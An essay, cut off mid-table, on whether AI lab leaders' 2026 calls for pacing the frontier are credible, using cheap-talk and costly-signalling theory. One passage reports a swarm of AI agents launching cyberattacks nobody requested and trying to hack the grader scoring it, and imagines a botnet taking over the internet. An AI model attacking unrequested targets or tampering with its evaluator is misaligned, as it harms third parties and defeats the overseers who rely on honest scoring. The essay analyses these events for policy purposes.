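# Are AI lab leaders' calls for a coordinated slowdown sincere signals or cheap talk?

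## What the lab leaders have said

In 2026 the heads of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) said publicly, several times, that their whole field should slow down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said so in January, at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. On 12 September Amodei published a plan for a slowdown, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis all publicly supported it the same day. All four men were competing to build better models at the time and continued to do so afterwards.

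People have interpreted the leaders' calls for a slowdown in several ways. The leaders may be making one another a real offer to coordinate, or they may be protecting their reputations, promoting the power of their own products, or hoping for regulations that smaller rivals could not afford to meet. A leader can have more than one of these motives, and can be sincere without giving listeners a good reason to believe him.

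What governments should do depends on whether the calls are sincere. If the labs want to slow down and only competition stops them, a government can help, for instance by letting them discuss limits without breaking antitrust law. If they don't want to, the same permission would let them collude, and a government that wants slower progress will have to impose it. The risk is greater for rival labs, because one that slows down in response to a bluff loses customers and researchers to the lab that bluffed. Employees who joined a company because it promised to be careful also have to decide whether to stay.

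### The labs and their vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. The American and British labs relevant here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI; and Meta, the owner of Facebook. Chinese companies also train strong models, but their leaders have taken no part in these exchanges, and their absence comes up in almost every one.

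Pacing means slowing improvements in AI capabilities while training continues. A pause is a temporary halt to some or all frontier training. Newspapers often conflate the two, but most of the lab leaders want pacing, and several have explicitly rejected a pause. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI models to build better AI models with less and less human work. It worries people because each generation of models would speed up the arrival of the next, until nobody had time to check one model before its successor appeared.

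### Four kinds of statement

The leaders' statements vary widely in how much they commit anyone to, so it helps to sort them before reviewing the record.

The weakest kind of statement is a wish, in which the speaker says only that a slower pace would be better. Shortly before Davos, when shortages of memory chips and other components were holding the industry back, Hassabis said in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast." He made no commitment that he could later be caught breaking.

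A conditional offer goes further. The speaker says he will slow down if named others do too, and a listener can, at least in principle, accept. At Davos a journalist asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and he answered "I think so." That was the closest either man came that week to a conditional offer about a pause, but it has gaps, discussed below.

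In September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its competitors did. Outsiders can find out within months whether a company has kept an unconditional pledge like this.

A lab leader can also ask a government to pass a law binding every company, including his own. Amodei did this in November, when he outlined legislation that would, among other things, put a speed limit on RSI. Such a request does not oblige the person making it to change anything until a legislature acts.

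A single speech or essay can contain several kinds of statement. Amodei's September essay contains all four, and much of the confusion about it comes from readers who mistook its wishes for pledges.

### Before Davos

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking every lab to stop training its most powerful systems for six months. Musk signed it, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. Hassabis later explained that only the signatories would have stopped, and that nobody could have monitored them.

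Two months later, all three men who had refused signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. It calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is strong evidence of what the leaders believed, or were willing to be seen believing, but it does not mention pace or commit the signatories to any action.

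OpenAI's leaders were more specific that same month. In *governance of superintelligence*, Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, suggested that the main projects might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, backed by a new international organisation. They also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted they did not yet know how to design a process for this. The idea of a shared limit on the pace of AI development is therefore at least three years older than the burst of enthusiasm for it in 2026.

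In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office, and another protester joined him. They asked Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if the other major labs agreed to do the same. The request was modest, since DeepMind would not have had to stop unless the others agreed to stop too. Hassabis did not make the statement at the time.

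### Davos, January 2026

The Davos remarks come from two separate conversations, and one of the most quoted lines has travelled under the wrong name.

In the first conversation, on 20 January, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, interviewed Hassabis and Amodei together. Much of it concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything within one or two years, while Hassabis spoke of five to ten. Hassabis then said a "slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting might be good, so that society could get things right, and added, "But that would require some coordination." Amodei replied, "I prefer your timelines."

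Minton Beddoes pointed out that Amodei could just slow down. Amodei replied that he could not, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. But he said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would come down to a competition between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out. Taken strictly, this is a conditional offer to one named rival. However, the condition depended on the American government, whose policy at the time was to sell the chips.

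At the very end, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope for AGI to take a little longer, and it was almost certainly Hassabis who answered, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The forum's own transcript attributes the line to him. Speech-recognition software produced that transcript, but the ones in Gee (2026), in *Letters #314/315*, and in dig.watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) agree with it. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, an account from the same week, attributes the line to Amodei, and many people have repeated it as his. The summary at the top of the dig.watch page also credits Amodei, which may be how the mistake spread. Amodei had already said much the same thing in his own words, so the error does not misrepresent his view, but it makes him sound more definite than he was and Hassabis less definite.

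The second conversation was Hassabis's interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. Robert Wright described it in his newsletter, and *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the passage. Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he said, and added that he had long hoped the labs would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near.

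Hassabis set the same condition that the hunger strikers had proposed four months earlier, that everyone else agrees, but he committed to less than they had asked for. He said that he thought he would advocate a pause, not that DeepMind would stop. He was also answering a hypothetical question from Chang, who had asked him to assume the difficult part, that every company in every country had already agreed.

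Transformer interpreted the two men's statements as describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party would prefer that all of them hold back but none will hold back alone. That fairly describes what they said about themselves, and neither had promised to do anything by the end of the week.

### Amodei's essay of 12 September

In January, Amodei wrote that the democracies could not slow down because the autocracies would carry on. Eight months later, he wanted to slow down deliberately and no longer thought this had to wait for China. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, compared the two positions. In the new essay, Amodei explained that two developments had changed his mind (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

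One was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build the next generation of AI. He said this was happening across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The other was what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack into the "grader", the program that was scoring its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei argued that this was partly luck, because the agents were badly misaligned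 but not very capable. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every lab to behave as though this one had happened to it.

Staff at several labs had signed a joint letter in July, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned with a public warning a few days before the essay came out. But the two triggers Amodei himself gives are technical.

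His remedy has three steps.

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier lab gives a team from an outside organisation, such as the nonprofit METR, continuing access much like an employee's. The team checks whether the lab is following its own safety practices and commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
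2. Democratic coordination. Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this is legally difficult, he notes, and would need government support.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that the other side is complying.

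These steps have very different conditions. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone, and Amodei asked governments to make the other labs match it. The second depends on the other labs and on Washington, and Amodei thinks the democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over China. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes him warning that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead" if the American labs slow by more than that. The third step has to be taken by governments, and companies can only ask them to take it.

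Amodei ranked possible agreements within the third step by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on RSI would be the hardest. He defended the speed limit by comparing it to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with its deterrent. He argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage and may improve safety a lot.

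The one thing Anthropic promised outright, embedded evaluators, does not slow anything down. An evaluator can report that a lab is moving recklessly but cannot make it stop. Amodei has a respectable reason for starting there: no lab can trust another's promise to slow down until somebody can check it, and he calls embedded evaluators the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable. But Anthropic did not pledge in the 12 September essay to slow its own research. Puel called the unilateral measures modest, and that seems right.

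Amodei proposed pacing AI development rather than stopping it. Under his definition, training and technical progress continue, but companies must take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders must confirm that they do. He said progress would "still seem fast", and he hoped to gain perhaps an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. He still thinks the 2023 pause proposal made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones.

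### Nine hours of replies

According to Berkowitz's timeline, Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in New York, and about an hour later Musk quoted it on X with the words "Dario is right." This surprised people because Musk had stayed out of the industry's earlier joint calls for a slowdown, though he had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause. At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis, the most guarded of the three, wrote at 7 p.m. that the details needed working through, "but the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment."

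So four rival labs appeared to agree within nine hours. What each man had taken on is another matter.

Musk's three words of agreement expressed a wish at most and committed him to nothing. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes a proposal he had made earlier in the year that labs test one another's models for a week or two before release. He argued that competitors understand the technology better than officials do and have every incentive to find faults. He did not say in his post that SpaceXAI would open its models to anyone.

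Altman went furthest. ABC News reported that he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit, which was the second unconditional pledge within days of the first. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, which removed an excuse that Amodei's second step had left available. In an interview released the same Saturday, he announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. He was vaguer about speed, giving no figure or date. He wrote on X that AI progress would remain rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because precautions such as monitoring have real costs. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported a longer reply in which he backed independent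 auditors and shared standards, repeated that pacing does not mean stopping, and warned against letting a few organisations concentrate the power of AI.

OpenAI had made its own requests a few days before Amodei's essay. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked for mandatory national safety requirements and said OpenAI would work with other labs on safety with or without the government's help. He also promised that the company would "advocate", the same verb as in Chang's question to Hassabis, international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that held back its own models.

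Hassabis promised nothing specific in September. Earlier in the year he had proposed an industry-funded standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. He had appeared at Davos as DeepMind's chief executive, but by September he was its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. It is hard to tell from outside how far someone in those posts can commit the company to anything.

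That night the investor and former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

### The dissenters

Three other prominent executives declined to join in, for three different reasons, all of which Huamani recorded.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought that coordination was unnecessary. He wrote that every lab has a duty and a motive to go no faster than safe training allows, that each can act on this by itself, and that liability for any harm already pushes them to do so. This implies a promise that Meta will go only as fast as is safe, but Meta alone would judge what counts as safe.

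Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips the labs use to train their models and would lose business if they trained less. He argued that market forces are already enough and that "we don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations." In his view, a company should hold a product back until it is confident that the market will appreciate it.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft dissented only in part. He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but he objected to who would be in charge. He wrote that the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and needed countries, universities and the rest of the industry. Of the three dissenters, only Zuckerberg heads one of the labs whose cooperation Amodei's second step would need, which makes his refusal more serious. If every other lab's offer depends on everyone joining, one firm refusal is enough to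 keep all the offers from taking effect.

### November and December

In November the talk moved from whether to slow down towards how to write a limit down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as promised, and had taken other first steps towards following the framework voluntarily, which he hoped to formalise over time. He also said, more bluntly than before, that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable.

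In the same passage he made a less noticed promise. He wrote that Anthropic carries on because he believes people can build AI safely, and that if the company ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". As worded, this is the strongest commitment in the record, because no rival or government has to act first. But it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which no evaluator can inspect.

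OpenAI proposed limiting capability itself. Its chief scientist laid the groundwork on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), where he wanted the labs to adopt perplexity as a common measure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average of −log p over the whole text, where p is the probability the model assigns to each word or word fragment that comes next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity is better, and Pachocki thinks that tracking it is the key to understanding progress in AI. He also published OpenAI's own scores, though he acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

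On 30 November, Altman and Brockman built on this with a policy proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed the people it serves. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a lab may pass each threshold only after showing that it has adequate safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make."

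This has the form of a conditional offer. Altman and Brockman want the rules to be shared so that cautious labs do not fall behind, and they pointed out that OpenAI had already paused some of its training in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. But the offer has no terms yet. As Constantin noted, they did not say what the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it, so a rival who wanted to accept on 1 December would not have known what it was agreeing to.

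Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, said he was eager to work on shared measures, and set out drawbacks that any limit based on loss would have to overcome. Loss describes a model after pretraining, so it does not capture the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as its makers want. Much of a modern model's capability comes from this second stage, and a lab could use it to make its models more capable while staying within a cap on loss.

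Ivanov had already made a rough estimate of how fast progress could continue under such a cap. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measures how quickly reasoning models whose weights anyone can download improved on a general index of capability when the perplexity of their base models stayed the same. They improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading labs are similar, a perfectly enforced cap on perplexity could cut the speed of progress by at most about half. Ivanov is not sure that they are similar, especially if a cap left post-training and extra computing at the time of use as the only ways to improve a model.

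## Cheap talk, costly signals and sincerity

Most of what the lab leaders said in 2026 was cheap talk in the economist's sense: a message that costs nothing to send, binds no one and can't be checked at the time. Musk's "Dario is right" meets all three conditions. Cheap talk can still be true, and people rely on it constantly. When two friends agree by phone to meet at a station, each believes the other because neither would gain by lying.

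### What words alone can convey

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models communication when the speaker might gain by lying. A sender knows a fact that matters to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender can say anything, but the receiver knows how their interests differ and discounts the sender's words accordingly. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender in effect reports a range in which the truth lies. They also found that the receiver can learn more when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

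Their standard example can be adapted to AI. Suppose a lab leader knows how dangerous the current pace of development is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A government thinks every value is equally likely and wants restrictions exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The leader wants them 0.1 stricter than that, perhaps because they would hamper his smaller rivals. An exact figure from him would be useless, because he would add 0.1 to the true value, the government would subtract it, and he would then add more.

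But the government can still believe two vaguer messages. "The danger is low" covers everything from 0 to 0.3, and the government responds with restrictions in the middle of that range, at 0.15. "The danger is high" covers 0.3 to 1, and the government responds with 0.65. If the true danger is exactly 0.3, the leader would like restrictions of 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so he has no preference between them. Below 0.3 he prefers the mild response and above it the strict one, so he tells the truth voluntarily in both cases.

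In this example, the leader's warnings are much vaguer than his reassurances. Because he always wants slightly more regulation than the public does, he can say quite precisely that things are fine, but his warnings only rule out the safest part of the scale. If the gap between his wishes and the government's shrinks to 0.01, he can distinguish as many as seven ranges on that scale. Once the gap reaches 0.25, his statements convey no information.

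A call for a slowdown can be informative to the public but empty to rival labs. Lab leaders and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, which gives the public some reason to listen. Rival labs have less reason, because every lab gains commercially when a competitor slows down, whether or not it plans to slow down itself. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection to promises of cooperation in general.

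Cheap talk can fail even when the speaker and listener share interests. Every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium in which the speaker's message doesn't depend on what they know and the listener ignores it. After years of solemn statements about AI, the public may be in that equilibrium, in which case even an honest warning will have no effect.

Economists distinguish cheap talk from claims that somebody can check. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* calls the second kind "verifiable disclosure", in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Silence is then informative, because listeners suspect that anyone with good news would have shared it. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit would turn some of the labs' cheap talk into verifiable disclosure. They can find out whether a lab skipped a safety test, but not whether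 its chief executive would really slow down if his rivals did.

### Signals that cost something

When nobody can check what speakers say, they can send a costly signal instead. The economist Michael Spence explained how this works in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers want able workers but cannot see ability directly. Suppose they pay 2 to people with a diploma, whom they take to be able, and 1 to everyone else. Suppose also that the effort of earning the diploma is equivalent to losing 0.75 in pay for an able person and 1.5 for a less able one. The diploma raises pay by 1, so only able people take the course. Employers can then infer ability from the diploma, even if the course taught nothing useful.

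The diploma is informative because the two costs differ. If the course cost everyone 0.75, everyone would take it and employers would learn nothing from the diploma. A costly signal is therefore an act that an insincere speaker would find too expensive to copy, and even a very expensive act can fail that test.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied the idea to governments that want other governments to believe them, and distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader who ties his hands arranges to suffer later if he breaks his word, for instance by making a promise so public that voters would punish him for dropping it. A leader who sinks costs spends money now, for instance on mobilising troops, and cannot recover it whatever happens next. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

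An AI lab can tie its hands by publicly promising to admit evaluators, because throwing them out later would embarrass it in front of staff and customers. It can sink a cost by delaying a model, because it can't recover the sales it missed. Admitting evaluators does both, since they take up staff time every month and make outsiders more likely to hear about a broken promise.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with distinguishing commitment from signalling, which scholars of international relations had often confused. Sinking a cost can be evidence of what someone wants, while tying one's hands changes what one will do and can bind even someone who wants something else.

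### Sincerity and credibility

A lab leader's call for a slowdown is sincere if he means what he says, and credible if listeners have good reason to believe he will act on it. People arguing about the lab leaders often confuse the two, but a call can be sincere, credible, both or neither.

| | Listeners have good reason to believe the promise | Listeners have little reason to believe it |
|---|---|---|
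| The speaker means it | A lab that wants to slow down delays its best model, at a price no bluffer would pay | A chief executive who honestly wishes for slower progress says so in an interview and does nothing more |
| The speaker does not mean it | A lab that would rather race deposits a huge sum with a third party and forfeits it if it breaks an agreed limit | A chief executive who plans to race tells reporters that he would love to slow down |

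The two chief executives in the right-hand column may use the same words. Hassabis's remark at Davos that a longer wait for human-level AI would be better for the world belongs in that column, and nothing in the remark shows whether he was sincere. He may have meant it, in which case the remark was both sincere and cheap talk.

In the bottom left cell, the lab doesn't want to slow down, but it will keep to the limit as long as the deposit is worth more than what it could gain by cheating and somebody would notice the cheating. A rival can safely match its pace without caring about its motives. An employee deciding whether to stay has more reason to care, because she needs to know how the company will behave in situations that no contract covers.

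### When a delay tells listeners something

Simple algebra shows when a delay is evidence of sincerity. Suppose a lab that delays loses a commercial lead worth L. A sincere lab values the added safety at v, and an insincere lab values it at zero. Either kind gains B if others believe it is sincere, perhaps because rivals slow down too or worried researchers stay. A lab that carries on as usual gains and loses nothing.

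The sincere lab will delay if B + v is greater than L. The insincere lab will refuse if B is less than L. The delay therefore separates the two kinds only if

L − v < B < L.

| L | v | B | Sincere lab's net gain from delaying (B + v − L) | Insincere lab's net gain (B − L) | Who would pay for belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 7 | 3 | −3 | Only the sincere lab |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | Both |
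| 10 | 6 | 3 | −1 | −7 | Neither |

In the top row, B lies inside the window (4 < 7 < 10), so anyone who sees the delay can conclude that the lab is sincere. In the middle row, the delay is so short that a bluffer would readily accept it too, so listeners who realise this learn nothing from it. Both labs may still delay, because refusing even a short delay would make a lab stand out.

In the bottom row, a sincere lab expects little benefit from convincing anyone, so it continues at full speed, much as an insincere lab would. The absence of a costly act is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, particularly if the lab expects people to be cynical whatever it does.

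The range of sacrifices that would distinguish a lab that cares more about safety from its rivals is exactly v wide. If the lab cares only slightly more than they do, it has very little room to prove it, because they would also make almost any sacrifice that it would.

Outsiders don't know any of these numbers, so in practice a delay shifts their opinion without settling it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a lab is sincere. She believes a sincere lab would make a certain delay nine times in ten and an insincere lab three times in ten. If the lab makes the delay, she should raise her estimate to 75 per cent. If she believes an insincere lab would also make it nine times in ten, her estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

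The algebra so far also assumes that both kinds of lab gain the same B, which may be badly wrong. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) studied the related problem of how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They concluded that sunk costs cannot provide this assurance. An aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from calming its rivals, because it gets to dominate them afterwards. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore deter the restrained one too.

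The same problem could arise among labs. If the sincere lab's v is still 6 and its B is still 7, it will accept a loss of up to 13 from delay. But if the insincere lab would gain 14 from being believed, because its rivals would slow down while it raced ahead, it will accept a loss of up to 14. Any delay long enough to deter the insincere lab would then be too long for the sincere lab to accept.

Whether this happens depends on what the sincere lab gains when its rivals slow down. In Patell and Guest's model, the restrained state gains nothing from dominance. But a lab leader who fears a catastrophe gains a safer world when his rivals slow down, and he might value that more than a bluffer values market share. Evaluators also help, because a lab has less to gain by pretending if others can catch it racing.

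Tied hands avoid the difficulty by making sincerity less important. In Patell and Guest's model, a large enough penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its promise leads the aggressive state to make the promise and keep it. If a lab would gain 20 by breaking an agreed limit but lose 25 in penalties, it will respect the limit whatever it privately wants. The labs all slow down, though nobody learns which are sincere. If the only penalty is a week of bad press, equivalent to a loss of perhaps 5, the insincere lab will make the promise and break it.

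Amodei's strategy for Anthropic has a similar aim. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract better staff, which pushes other companies to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is good for safety if the practice works. But a practice that helps a company hire makes up for part of what the company gives up to adopt it, and once every company has adopted it, it no longer shows which ones are sincere. Amodei also calls Anthropic's recent steps "a demonstration of our belief", but such steps demonstrate less as more companies copy them.

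Whether a signal is convincing also depends on its intended audience. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants American labs to halt AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiating an international slowdown (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the labs resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. The labs would give up far more by halting than by making a speech. But a Chinese official who had followed Patell and Guest's argument could reply that a country bent on dominance might also accept a short halt if it made its main rival less wary. The official would want to see how much of the American lead was really at risk.

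### *Decoding Intentions* and OpenAI's board

Researchers had applied this theory to AI companies three years before the calls of 2026. In October 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions* by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time.

They added two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair, drawing on the political scientist Kai Quek. Installment costs come in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover some of them later by acting as promised. Quek's example is a government that shows it is ready to fight by building bomb shelters, which are useful only if war comes. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), Quek found through experiments that all four kinds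 can make a message more credible when the costs are high, and that reducible costs can do so even when they are low.

CSET gave AI examples of each type of costly signal. Public commitments to test models tie hands. Investment in testing facilities is a sunk cost, ongoing verification and systems for tracking AI chips in data centres impose installment costs, and research into making models easier to interpret is a reducible cost. Interpretability research seems the weakest evidence of good intentions, because it could also help a reckless company fix its products, whereas Quek's bomb shelters benefit only a government that does what it threatened.

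The brief also defined costly signals loosely, as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if he backs down. That describes tied hands well, but the sender bears a sunk cost whether or not he backs down. The distinction matters for the labs because a company can point to money it has already spent on safety and still be free to do whatever it likes next.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner then compared OpenAI with Anthropic. Alongside GPT-4, OpenAI had published a "system card", which described the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Anthropic had held back its first Claude model until another company released a similar one. The three found the system card a poor signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety and the delay a good signal of Anthropic's, because Anthropic had given up possible revenue. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI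 was boardroom power struggle*, they also criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "frantic corner-cutting" that its release seemed to set off at other companies.

Altman was furious about the paper. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reported that he reprimanded Toner by email and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it over a data breach. Toner later said that Altman then began lying to other directors to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). According to The Decoder, citing the New Yorker, the directors compared notes and realised that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, and regarded the discussions as normal boardroom debate.

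The board dismissed Altman that November. He returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. She has since said that the press overplayed the paper's role. She told an interviewer that, after years of plausible explanations, the four directors who fired Altman could no longer believe what he told them. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Altman's reaction suggests that he thought an unflattering comparison with Anthropic could do OpenAI real harm. If so, reputational penalties matter somewhat in this industry, and public promises constrain the people who make them at least a little. The affair is less encouraging about verification. OpenAI's directors could not work out what to believe even though they had the legal power to question their chief executive, and rival labs and newspaper readers know much less than the directors did.

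### Limits of the theory

The separating condition treats L as a known number, but L is hard to measure for real labs. The same act can also be a much weaker signal at one company than at another.

One reason is wealth. A rich firm can pay a fine or fund a safety institute with little effect on its finances, so listeners learn little from the payment. Patell and Guest expect the problem to grow, since AI may create so much wealth that sums that look enormous today become trivial. They suggest that the deposits a state would forfeit by breaking its word should consist of things AI would not make more abundant, or of amounts that rise as the economy grows. For labs, the obvious scarce resource is time, because no company can recover a lost month and the leading labs are close enough together for a month to matter.

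The main recent example is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, which Amodei revealed on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called this "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the delay shortened Anthropic's lead by the full six weeks, he is right. But outsiders cannot see what the chips and researchers were doing in the meantime, or whether the run would have started late anyway, so they can't tell whether L was 10 or 2.

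OpenAI's costs are just as hard to judge. Heath (2026) reported in August that the company's largest frontier reinforcement-learning run was on hold while it studied what Altman called "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI said that its expanded monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it was watching. That figure does not cover all of OpenAI's internal use, so the overall increase could be far smaller. Heath also offered three explanations for why Anthropic had not announced anything similar at the time: its alignment work might be better, its internal models might be less capable, or it might have seen warning signs and kept quiet. These explanations imply very different things about Anthropic's sincerity, and nobody outside the company could tell which was right.

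A company may also bear a cost for reasons unrelated to slowing the field. Lotz reported that Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Any lab would want to protect its most valuable asset from theft, however little it cared about safety. If better security is worth 4 to any company, a delay that appears to cost 10 really costs 6. That is less than the 7 that being believed is worth in the example above, so an insincere lab would make the delay too. Part of Anthropic's delay may well have been evidence of sincerity, but not all of it.

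Intentions can also change after the signal. Patell and Guest show that a promise that would be credible from a government with fixed aims can lose its credibility if rivals think those aims may change. In their model, a rival should hold back only if the chance of such a change is no greater than c/V, where c is what the rival loses by acting now and V is what it loses if the promise fails. To adapt this to labs, suppose that a company loses 5 by refusing to cooperate and 50 by trusting a promise that then collapses. It should cooperate only if it puts the chance of collapse at 10 per cent or less. Leaders move on, and boards and shareholders can overrule them. After Hassabis changed jobs, even a rival who was sure he had meant what he said at Davos would have had to ask whether his successor agreed.

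## When "I would slow down if everyone did" carries information

Even if a rival believes that a lab leader means what he says and that his successor will too, she still has to judge whether his lab would keep a promise to slow down once hers had done so. That depends on what each lab stands to gain. Transformer interpreted the Davos remarks as describing a prisoner's dilemma, and the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 lab employees, described "intense competitive pressure" on every company not to slow down by itself.

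But if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, "I would slow down if everyone did" is false, because a lab in that position races even when everyone else has slowed. The leaders' words fit the assurance game, or stag hunt, much better.

### Two games for two labs

Suppose two labs each choose once whether to slow down or race, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented, and Lab A's comes first in each cell. A higher payoff means an outcome the lab likes better, counting both its business and the risk of catastrophe.

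**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Lab A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

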